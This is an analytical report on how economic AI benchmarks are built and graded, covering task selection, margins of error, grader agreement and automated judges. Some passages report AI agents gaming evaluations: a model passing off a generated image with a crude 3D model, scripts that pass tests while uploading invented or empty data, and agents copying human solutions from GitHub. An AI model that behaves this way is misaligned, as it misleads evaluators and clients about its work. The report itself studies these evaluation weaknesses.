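In February 2026, Brand and Burnham found that the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader could have cited the first score to argue that AI was better than most professionals, or the last to argue that it could do almost none of their work.

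The gap has little to do with which model led each suite. GPT-5.2 took all three tests and scored about 71%, 23% and 2.5%.

Task length does not appear to explain the differences in scores. APEX-Agents had the shortest tasks of the three suites, yet its best score was less than half of GDPval's. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people 29 hours on average, but the Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

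The type of output seems to matter more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which AI models make largely by writing text and code. The freelance clients wanted animations and 3D models, and in early 2026 AI models were much worse at visual work than at text. Even within APEX-Agents, the top three AI models scored five to seven points lower on tasks that required a file than on those that required a message.

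Grading can't explain the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores, since both compare the AI's work with a professional's. It does help explain the APEX-Agents score. In the January study, GPT-5.2 met 38.7% of the rubric criteria on average but completed only 23.0% of tasks, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. Vidgen and colleagues also ran every task eight times. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of tasks and all eight times on 11.0%. So 11%, 23% and 40% are all accurate descriptions of the same model's performance on the same tasks. The 11% figure is the most relevant to an employer who can't check every answer.

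How test makers choose tasks affects the scores. Mercor's experts tried their drafts on leading models as they wrote, and used the results to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. A suite built this way will start with low scores even if models are good at most of what the profession does. The same is true of GDPx, whose makers wanted plenty of room for scores to rise above the best model's. GDPval's reviewers also screened out tasks that looked too simple, but they only required that a task seem likely to take substantially more than five minutes.

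Finally, APEX-Agents requires a model to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only what the task needs. Brand and Burnham compared finished suites and didn't vary these features one at a time, so the effect of each feature on the scores is unknown. Most likely, visual work lowered the Remote Labor Index score, and deliberately difficult tasks with all-or-nothing grading lowered the APEX-Agents score. None of the three percentages is the share of a profession's work that AI can do.

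### How much depends on the agent setup?

To act as an agent, a model needs software around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold. The harness determines which tools the model has, how it receives the contents of the screen and what information it keeps from earlier steps. Two teams can get different results from the same model on the same tasks because they used different harnesses.

Sun and colleagues tested how much a model's score depends on the setup it runs in, using 152 public tasks. GPT-5.5 completed between 19.1% and 24.0% of them across five setups, a difference of about seven tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, varied more, completing 7.2% in OpenAI's own Codex, 11.8% in a simple setup the researchers wrote, and 20.5% in OpenClaw. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 therefore more than tripled the score in Codex, from 7.2% to 24.0%, but raised it only from 20.5% to 21.1% in OpenClaw.

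GPT-5.4 may be an extreme case. Sun and colleagues estimate that, among well-engineered setups, the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of setup. They also sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and traced about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach, which better tools would not obviously fix. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote improvised scripts when a professional would have used specialized software.

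Simple changes to the prompt can improve results a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its work, including by converting its files to images and looking at them. It did this conversion in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. An office could write the same instruction, so a score without it understates what the office could get from the model.

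Changes in the setup also make the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index harder to interpret. Early agents had an hour per project and little professional software. Even after upgrades, Brand and Burnham thought the tools were a poor fit, because programs such as Photoshop don't run on the agents' Linux desktop. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 applications and a graphics processor when they needed one. It had also added a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Most models had a budget of $50 per project, but Fable 5, which costs more to run, had $150.

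These conditions are sensible for testing what AI can do for a client now, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved. That would require running the older models again in the new setup. The setup is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 under similar conditions, though with a larger budget.

### The makers' case for task suites

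Patwardhan and colleagues argue that testing what models can do gives governments, employers and workers earlier warning than counting the firms that use AI or looking for its effects in GDP. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to reorganise and regulators had to catch up. The Remote Labor Index supports this argument, since the number of successful projects rose from six to 38 in less than a year while AI still fell short on most of the work. GDPval provided a similar warning in 2025 but can't provide much more, because the leading models now have similar scores near the top.

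The suites are also easier to repeat than experience in the workplace. Two firms that try the same model will have different clients, staff and deadlines, and neither can rerun last month with a different model. Vidgen and colleagues switched off web access so that every model had the same information, and published their tasks, rubrics and testing software. Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of their tasks, so that developers could not train on the rest, and plan to rotate in new ones. GDPval is harder to repeat exactly because it depends on human graders and the live web. By February 2026, two of its public tasks relied on web pages that no longer worked, and about 5% called for work as of a date that had passed, such as an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025.

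The makers' most important argument is that higher scores indicate greater usefulness. OpenAI's researchers modelled an expert who asks the AI for a deliverable, reviews it, tries again if it isn't good enough and does the work by hand if all attempts fail. They estimated that this could save time and money compared with working without AI. Brand and Burnham, who built none of the suites, also expect higher scores to go with greater real-world usefulness. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. Their forecast is fairly modest, since it concerns AI as an assistant for separate tasks, and they say explicitly that high scores would not mean the end-to-end automation of these professions.

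Sun and colleagues go further, writing that an agent that passes their exam "demonstrates readiness" for sustained, valuable work in the relevant profession. Of the 122 public tasks on the current leaderboard, two are legal, and one of those requires the agent to calculate fees from a billing register.

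## Do the selected tasks represent the occupation?

How well a set of tasks represents an occupation depends on how many tasks it includes and how its makers choose them. Two legal tasks are too few to represent legal practice, but a much larger set can also mislead if its makers consistently leave out certain kinds of work. OpenAI's account of GDPval is detailed enough to examine each of its makers' choices.

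### How OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks

GDPval covers nine sectors that together made up about 76% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. It leaves out construction, agriculture and transport, which each fell below its cutoff of 5% of GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers, which put private detectives in retail. From each sector, they then chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages (number of workers times average pay).

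Large total wages don't imply high pay. Ranking within sectors also means that the total wages needed to make the list vary widely. Concierges came fifth in real estate with $1.8 billion a year in total wages. Medical secretaries came fifth in health care with $37.9 billion, so a health care occupation with twenty times the concierges' total could have missed the list. Every occupation has the same number of tasks in GDPval, so concierges count as much towards the overall score as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion in total.

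GDPval identified mostly digital occupations by having GPT-4o label each O\*NET task as digital or not. It weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and included occupations where digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Registered nurses met this threshold. Up to 40% of a qualifying occupation's weighted tasks can therefore be physical or face-to-face work, which GDPval leaves out. The weights also reflect how often a task is done, but not how long it takes. A nurse may update charts twenty times in a shift and still spend most of the shift with patients.

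Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital scores against a measure that economists use to classify work. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks involved more analysis and less manual work. This supports calling the selected occupations knowledge work, but it does not show whether the test tasks are a fair sample of each occupation.

Selection was systematic only down to the level of occupations. Experts wrote tasks from their own experience and then matched them to statements on the O\*NET list, rather than writing a task for each statement in a random sample. The experts could not use tasks that required physical work, extensive know-how that is hard to write down, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people.

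These exclusions affect some occupations much more than others. They may matter little for editors, but GDPval's 44 occupations also include customer service representatives, estate agents, sales managers and social workers, whose work consists largely of communicating with people. In one public task, the AI has to email a reply to an enquiry about a retirement savings plan. A phone call from an angry customer who has misread the plan would be out of scope.

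Experts rated how representative each public task was of their occupation, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. Because each task was rated separately, these ratings don't show whether the tasks together represent the occupation. A property lawyer could give thirty tasks about leases five out of five each, and the thirty would still be a poor sample of what lawyers do.

### How much of the work do the tasks cover?

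Patwardhan and colleagues report that the 220 public tasks involve 25 of O\*NET's 35 skills (71.4%), 26 of its 41 work activities (63.4%) and 208 of 1,470 task statements (14.15%). They don't explain where the 1,470 comes from, but it averages about 33 statements for each of the 44 occupations.

The percentages differ so much because the categories differ in breadth. "Getting information" is a work activity, and almost any research memo involves it. A task statement is much closer to an actual assignment, such as drafting a lease. OpenAI's claim that GDPval covers the majority of work activities uses one of the broader categories. A firm that wants to know which of its lawyers' duties have been tested needs coverage measured by task statements.

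The 14% figure probably understates the coverage of the full set, since the other 1,100 tasks must cover some further statements. But the measure is also lenient, because a single test task is enough to count a statement as covered. In another version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues call the contents "digital knowledge-work tasks", which is more accurate than the title's "real-world economically valuable tasks".

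O\*NET's task lists are incomplete. Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that the database lacks, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). The interviews also missed tasks, matching only 75% of those that O\*NET lists. Any estimate of how much of an occupation a benchmark covers therefore depends on the task list used.

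GDPval nevertheless compares well with other benchmarks in coverage. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, 2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total, and used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET's occupations and work activities. By their count, GDPval's public tasks cover 24 of the 41 work activities, which is more than any other benchmark and close to OpenAI's own count of 26. The public tasks also cover 11 of 23 job families, and no other benchmark covers more.

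Across the 43 benchmarks, most tasks are in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%, even though Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. The benchmarks also barely test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. The researchers attribute this to "methodological convenience", because test makers favour work they can describe in a prompt and check easily.

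Mercor used a similar method for its October 2026 benchmark map. It chose 29 benchmarks, had an AI model match their prompts to O\*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. (This number matches GDPval's 208 task statements by coincidence.) Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

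Coverage is also uneven within fields. Test makers have concentrated on occupations with large total wages, so the benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of legal secretaries' or court clerks'. In health care, the benchmarks cover at least one task for 12 of 89 practitioner occupations.

Mercor calls these results provisional and gives several reasons why the true coverage is higher. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, it limited the number from each job family, and it left out benchmarks on which the leading models already score near the top. The last choice matters most for judging what AI can do, since a task can appear uncovered because models already do it well. Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Still, Wang and colleagues, who did not cap the number of software benchmarks, also found that benchmarks neglect most other work.

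Even in software, the best-covered field, the tests concentrate on one part of the job. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to present their latest models. Of the eight with enough documentation to classify, seven report the share of solutions that pass a set of checks. Two also score qualities such as how easy the code is to maintain. A high pass rate is evidence that an agent can implement a change someone has described. It may not show that the agent can work out what users need, design a system, review a colleague's code or maintain an old program for years.

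### Which way does selection push the score?

The need to grade the results limits which tasks every suite can include. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork. They dropped work that needs someone on site, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped back-end development, the programming behind a website, because graders couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. This left 43 categories, of which 23 are in the final set. Freelancers supplied 550 projects, and the makers kept 240 after removing, among others, those that required interaction with people.

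Because people had to judge each result by eye or ear, the index favoured visual projects, at which models were weak, over back-end code, at which they were strong. This probably lowered its scores. In most other suites, selecting tasks that can be graded raises scores. Developers can easily train models on work that a script can check, because the script can reward the model thousands of times without a human grader. A suite of such tasks therefore covers the parts of the occupation on which models have trained most.

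The index's makers defend it as a highly representative sample of remote work, and they have some evidence, since the projects' average length matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But this doesn't show that the projects' content is representative, because an index made up entirely of 29-hour animations would have the same average length.

Selecting tasks because models fail them lowers scores. Suppose a model can do 90 of an accountant's 100 ordinary tasks. If a test maker keeps the ten tasks it fails and ten that it can do, the model will score 50%. Mercor's experts made their APEX-Agents tasks harder after trying them on leading models, and Kan and colleagues wanted GDPx tasks that the best models would solve less than 20% of the time. Such tasks can be hard for people too. According to Barton, licensed accountants averaged about 37% on simplified tasks from another Mercor suite.

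This kind of selection can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 draft tasks, and a test maker tries each task once and keeps the 50 that the model fails. The model's score on those 50 is zero, but if the test maker runs the same model again, it will solve about 25 of them. Part of the rise in a new benchmark's scores may therefore be due to chance rather than better models. Trying each task several times before selection reduces this effect.

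GDPval's milder filter against very simple tasks may also have lowered its scores a little, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours.

The pressure to write tasks that are easy to package works in the opposite direction. An expert asked for a test task will naturally think of work with a clear request, a few files and a finished product, rather than a week spent calming a dispute between two departments. Brand and Burnham add that test makers remove personal and proprietary details, which may leave the data simpler than the original. Both probably raise scores. When Wang and colleagues analysed records of agents at work, the agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled to find information and coordinate with others.

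Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so researchers can't correct a score for them. They could start by recording everything a sample of workers does for a month, then noting which activities they can't turn into test tasks. Those activities would at least show what kind of work the score leaves out.

### How much can thirty tasks show?

Even when tasks are selected without bias, a model's score on a small sample can differ substantially from its success rate across the occupation by chance. If test makers draw tasks at random, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the model's true success rate and *n* is the number of tasks drawn. For a model that would succeed on exactly half of the occupation's tasks, this equals 0.98/√*n*.

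| Tasks in the sample | Margin of error at a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 5 (one occupation in GDPval's public set) | 44 points either way |
| 30 (one occupation in the full set) | 18 points |
| 220 (the whole public set) | 7 points |
| 1,320 (the full set) | 3 points |

The overall score is therefore fairly precise, but the scores for single occupations are not. With 30 tasks, a model that can do half the work will usually score between 32% and 68%. With five tasks, the range is 6% to 94%. Patwardhan and colleagues published a chart of win rates by occupation for the public set, and many of the differences could be due to chance. To reduce the margin of error for one occupation to five percentage points, OpenAI would need about 384 tasks, or almost 17,000 for all 44 occupations.

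Each model received nine verdicts on every public task, or 45 per occupation. Nine verdicts on one medical quote are evidence about only that quote, so putting 45 into the formula gives a margin of 15 points, which is too small. If every grader agrees on which deliverable is better, the second to ninth verdicts add no information, and the margin stays at 44 points.

When graders disagree, adding graders reduces the part of the error that comes from their disagreement. The variance of the average is *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*), where *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of verdicts per task, *B* is the variation between tasks, and *W* is the variation between verdicts on the same task. More graders shrink only the second term. For example, suppose graders prefer the AI's work 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. With five tasks, going from one grader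 to nine cuts the margin of error from 44 points to 29, but getting it below 26 requires more tasks, no matter how many graders there are.

The approximation is also unreliable for samples as small as five. If a model succeeds on all five tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model never fails. If it succeeds on four, the upper limit is 115%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids both problems, giving 57% to 100% for five successes out of five and 38% to 96% for four. With 15 successes out of 30, the two methods give almost the same interval.

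The real margins of error are probably wider, because tasks written by the same expert tend to be similar. GDPval had at least five qualified experts per occupation. If five experts wrote six tasks each, and results on tasks by the same expert had a correlation of 0.2, the 30 tasks would provide as much information as 15 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 18 points to 25. Small samples are less of a problem for comparisons between models, since all the models are tested on the same tasks. A set too small to show how much of a nurse's paperwork AI can handle may still show which of two models handles it better.

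None of these intervals account for biased selection, which can shift scores more than chance does. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored about 23 points below its public score on Mercor's extended version of GDPval. That drop is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error for 220 tasks at the public score is only about five points.

### Broader samples and deliberately narrow ones

Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to base a general-purpose benchmark on shares of GDP or on O\*NET, and they built GDPx around the few fields where they expect AI to earn the most. GDPval's figures give their criticism some support. Real estate is its largest sector, with 13.8% of GDP, but much of that output is rent. GDPval selects five occupations from each sector, and the five in real estate earn about $62 billion in total, compared with $586 billion for the five in health care.

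Hard tasks from a few fields are a sensible choice for comparing the most capable models. But without routine work in the suite, even a high score on GDPx couldn't show what share of a lawyer's or financial analyst's work a model can do.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead tested as many kinds of work as they could. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered 6,648 O\*NET tasks with 12,078 written assignments and gave each assignment to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work made more than 60,000 evaluations, rating from 1 to 9 how a manager would see each response. A score of 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

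The responses were usable without edits 60% of the time, at least as good as an average worker's 49.7% of the time, and better 27% of the time. These figures include older and smaller models. For leading models on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of usable responses rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 points.

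Mertens and colleagues found success rates between 49.8% and 69.0% in all 22 job families, which is strong evidence against the suspicion that models look capable only because test makers picked favourable occupations. The sample is also large enough to compare some of the families. Legal work had the lowest success rate, based on 600 evaluations of roughly 120 assignments. Even if the assignments, rather than the evaluations, are treated as the sample, the 19-point gap between legal work and the top family is too large to attribute to chance.

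The top family, however, was installation, maintenance and repair. The researchers had first used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, so in this family the models did written work, such as reports and instructions, not repairs. Each prompt had to contain all the information needed, responses could not exceed 700 words, and the researchers dropped assignments that evaluators found unrealistic. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions exclude work with files and software and long exchanges with other people, and they don't claim that AI could soon automate all human work. Their sample covers a much broader range of occupations than GDPval's, but in some ways a narrower range of work within each one.

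How much a benchmark score shows about an occupation depends on how much of the work the benchmark covers. Suppose a suite covers 60% of an occupation's work and a model succeeds on 85% of that. The model could do anywhere from 51% of the work, if it failed at everything untested, to 91%, if it succeeded at all of it. If the suite covered only 14% of the work, the same success rate would give a range of 12% to 98%. Narrowing the range requires a reason to think that the untested tasks are like the tested ones, or knowledge of how they differ. For a registered nurse, the true figure must be towards the lower end, because a language model can't lift a patient or put in a drip.

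## What does an expert's grade measure?

A suite could sample an occupation fairly and still mislead if its graders reward the wrong things or miss serious errors. The professional suites use three grading methods. An expert can compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which, a person or an AI model can score it against a rubric, or a program can test it, for example by running code that the AI wrote.

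An expert may overlook a wrong figure that looks plausible, or prefer a file because of its layout. A rubric covers only what its author thought of, and a test covers only what someone could express in code. A test can also fail good work that differs from the solution its author had in mind.

### How far do experts agree?

GDPval's headline scores come from blind comparisons. To see how consistent its graders were, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's file, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They calculated the agreement between two graders of the same file as 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|, where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the graders' scores. Agreement averaged 71%.

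Two graders who tossed coins would agree on 50% of pairs. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose files graders seldom preferred. If two graders each choose the human's file 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs even if they choose independently. The 71% average may therefore overstate how well graders agree on close comparisons, which are the ones that matter when a developer announces that its model has reached expert level.

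Some of the disagreement is probably a legitimate difference in taste. But suppose that each pair has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that graders get it wrong independently and equally often. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. These errors would pull win rates toward 50%. A model whose work was really better on 10% of tasks would win 24% of verdicts, and one whose work was better on 90% would win 76%. Averaging more verdicts doesn't fix this, though taking the majority verdict on each task would help.

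The comparisons were also not fully blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from filenames but left the text unchanged. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognises the AI's file may mark it down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review code about how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated checks without asking for an explanation of them. For refactors, which tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's change than a human's, and 21 were more willing. GDPval's graders judged finished files that weren't labelled as AI or human work, so nobody knows how large the effect was, but recognition more likely lowered the AI's scores than raised them.

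Appearance also influenced the experts' verdicts. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and had the fewest problems following instructions, but it won or tied 39% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1, which stood out for formatting and slide layout, won or tied 47.6%. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Instructing GPT-5 to check its files before submitting raised its win rate by five percentage points and cut the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%.

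A win rate combines flaws in presentation and accuracy into one number. Clients are right to care about an unreadable slide, but an employer can fix an ugly spreadsheet in minutes, whereas an incorrect one may go unnoticed for months.

### How bad were the losing deliverables?

A memo slightly duller than the human's lowers a win rate as much as one that recommends fraud. To separate such cases, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the occupation to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The table gives the approximate share of each rating, with the two middle figures worked out by subtraction.

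| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Model better | The new rater disagreed with the original grader and preferred the AI's work | 23% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's was stronger | 48% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | 26% |
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis | 3% |

The raters therefore considered most of the losing files usable, but about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, which implies that about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and about 2% were catastrophic.

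Those two estimates assume that every deliverable that won or tied was fit for use, but the experts didn't check this. A grader who preferred a medical memo for its clarity could have missed a wrong dose. The experts also didn't rate the human deliverables this way, so the figures can't show whether GPT-5 made dangerous mistakes more often than the professionals did.

Two models with the same win rate can carry very different risks. Suppose models A and B each win or tie 85% of comparisons. All of A's losses are merely subpar, while one in ten of B's is catastrophic. Over a thousand assignments, B would produce about 15 catastrophic failures and A none. GPT-5.5, at 84.9%, loses far less often than GPT-5 did, but we can't tell from its win rate whether its catastrophic errors have fallen in proportion.

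Small suites are also poor at detecting rare errors. If a model has probability *p* of making a catastrophic error on each task, its chance of making none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model that makes no catastrophic errors on 220 tasks could therefore still have an error rate of 1.4%, and one that makes none on a single occupation's 30 tasks could have a rate of about 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would require about 3,000 tasks without a catastrophic error, and graders able to recognize such errors.

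### What happens when an AI does the grading?

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a model to compare GDPval deliverables as experts do. On average, this automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's improvement over chance was about three quarters of a second expert's.

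The automated grader's errors may not be evenly spread. It is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when the work came from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python and had difficulty with sounds other than speech. OpenAI recommends using human experts as the main grading method.

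The Center for AI Safety ran a harder test of automated grading on the Remote Labor Index. Its judge, built from a leading AI agent, opened the tested AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as human evaluators had (3.3%). Then they gave it work from two newer models.

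| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240 projects) | 17.9% (43) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20) | 18.8% (45) | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models much as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. It could help a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better. But a forecaster relying on it would have concluded that AI could do almost one in five freelance projects, when human evaluators accepted at most one in twelve.

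In one project, for example, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. Designers normally make such images from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 instead used an image generator to make an attractive picture, and submitted it with a crude, misshapen 3D model. To catch the substitution, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. The Center for AI Safety points out that agents are still weak at operating this kind of software, so an AI judge tends to share the weaknesses of the AI it is grading.

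The threshold probably worked on the earlier models because their failures were easier to see. As models learn to produce work that looks finished, a judge that relies on appearance will accept more of their work. An automated grader that matched human experts on last year's models may therefore not match them on this year's.

### Comparing what a task requires with what its grade covers

Judges can be fooled, and some grades also leave out part of the required work. Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a record with four entries to make these omissions visible. They illustrate it with the file-upload task from Mercor's APEX-SWE, where every test could pass even if user records were altered.

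| Entry | What it describes | In the file-upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work that the task stands for | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools and role the AI receives, and where in the workflow it starts | A file of user records, login credentials and a simulated cloud storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script, and an uploaded file whose rows match the original |
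| Evaluated result | The part of the work product that the grade covers | Whether the script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place |

The last two rows differ because no test compares the uploaded records with the originals. Of the three altered scripts that passed, one uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. Mercor's rubric for the task lists reading the original file, but the pass or fail result depends only on the tests.

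If a task's grading leaves out a requirement, the omission is an evaluation gap when the requirement appears in the task's own materials or follows from the benchmark makers' claims. It is a limit of scope when the requirement comes only from an analyst's knowledge of such work. In the GDPval task on grant management, the AI has to build a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. The prompt requires the tool to work for all types of applicant, and makes an exception to its format for conflicts of interest. The task's 54-point public rubric covers neither requirement, so each is an evaluation gap. The rubric also leaves out a sign-off, but that is only a limit of scope because neither the prompt nor OpenAI's claims about GDPval include one.

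These gaps affect rubric scores more than GDPval's headline win rates, because an expert comparing two finished tools can notice that one doesn't work for universities. A benchmark maker should close an evaluation gap or make a narrower claim. But this rule lets makers avoid some gaps by claiming very little, while journalists and customers go on drawing broader conclusions.

Hua and colleagues found that altered data could pass the tests in 13 of 25 integration tasks, including the file-upload task. In ten of the 13, the tests checked only part of what the deliverable should have taken from the source data, and in the other three they checked none of it. One of those three tasks is to archive tickets from a customer support system. A script passed all 14 tests without contacting the system. It uploaded a table with headings but no rows and reported zero archived tickets.

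Of the 13 tasks with gaps, 11 produce many records, whereas 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value. Two of the researchers coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25. A third later matched the final coding on all 25, but only after the team had clarified its definitions using the same tasks. For most of the 13 tasks with gaps, the finding rests on reading the test code, since the researchers ran faulty scripts for only two.

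The audit shows that wrong data could pass, but it does not show how often models have passed that way. A model that tries to do the task will usually upload the real file. Models are more likely to submit wrong data if developers also use such tests to reward them during training, because an empty table then gets the same reward as a full one.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

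In open-source software, researchers can compare test results with the judgment of the people who would have to maintain the code. A programmer who wants to change a project submits the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main coding benchmarks, contains 500 real problems from such projects. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests.

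METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first compared tests with human review on a small scale. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human authors' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The staff estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, while the original authors had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each problem. A draft that a maintainer would reject could therefore still have saved time.

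For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

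After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, and roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points. Maintainers rejected some solutions over style or the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, despite passing the tests. The results were similar when METR also counted solutions that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so minor objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

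The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

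Acceptance can be much higher in practice. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the agent-written refactors it studied. That figure isn't directly comparable with METR's. It covers one type of change, and in ordinary development people can discard poor attempts before submitting and ask for revisions afterwards.

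Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. In a small check of SWE-bench Verified, METR found only one problem out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted a solution that failed the tests. But such rejections could be more common in benchmarks whose makers screened their tests less carefully.

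Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, tried to build maintainers' judgment into the grade. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the grading criteria and decided which failures would block a merge. A solution with any of those failures gets zero.

In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainers treated this as a reason to reject the solution. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best scores on the benchmark, with 51.8% on the full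 set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

FrontierCode uses tests and other programmatic checks where possible, but an AI model judges qualities such as readability. Berndt and colleagues caution that researchers still need to validate rubric scores of this kind as measures of code quality, and the Remote Labor Index gives good reason to take that caution seriously. A model can also submit a good solution that isn't its own work. METR had to exclude attempts in which the agent found the human's solution on GitHub, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark's newer version gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet.

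### How much weight can expert grades bear?

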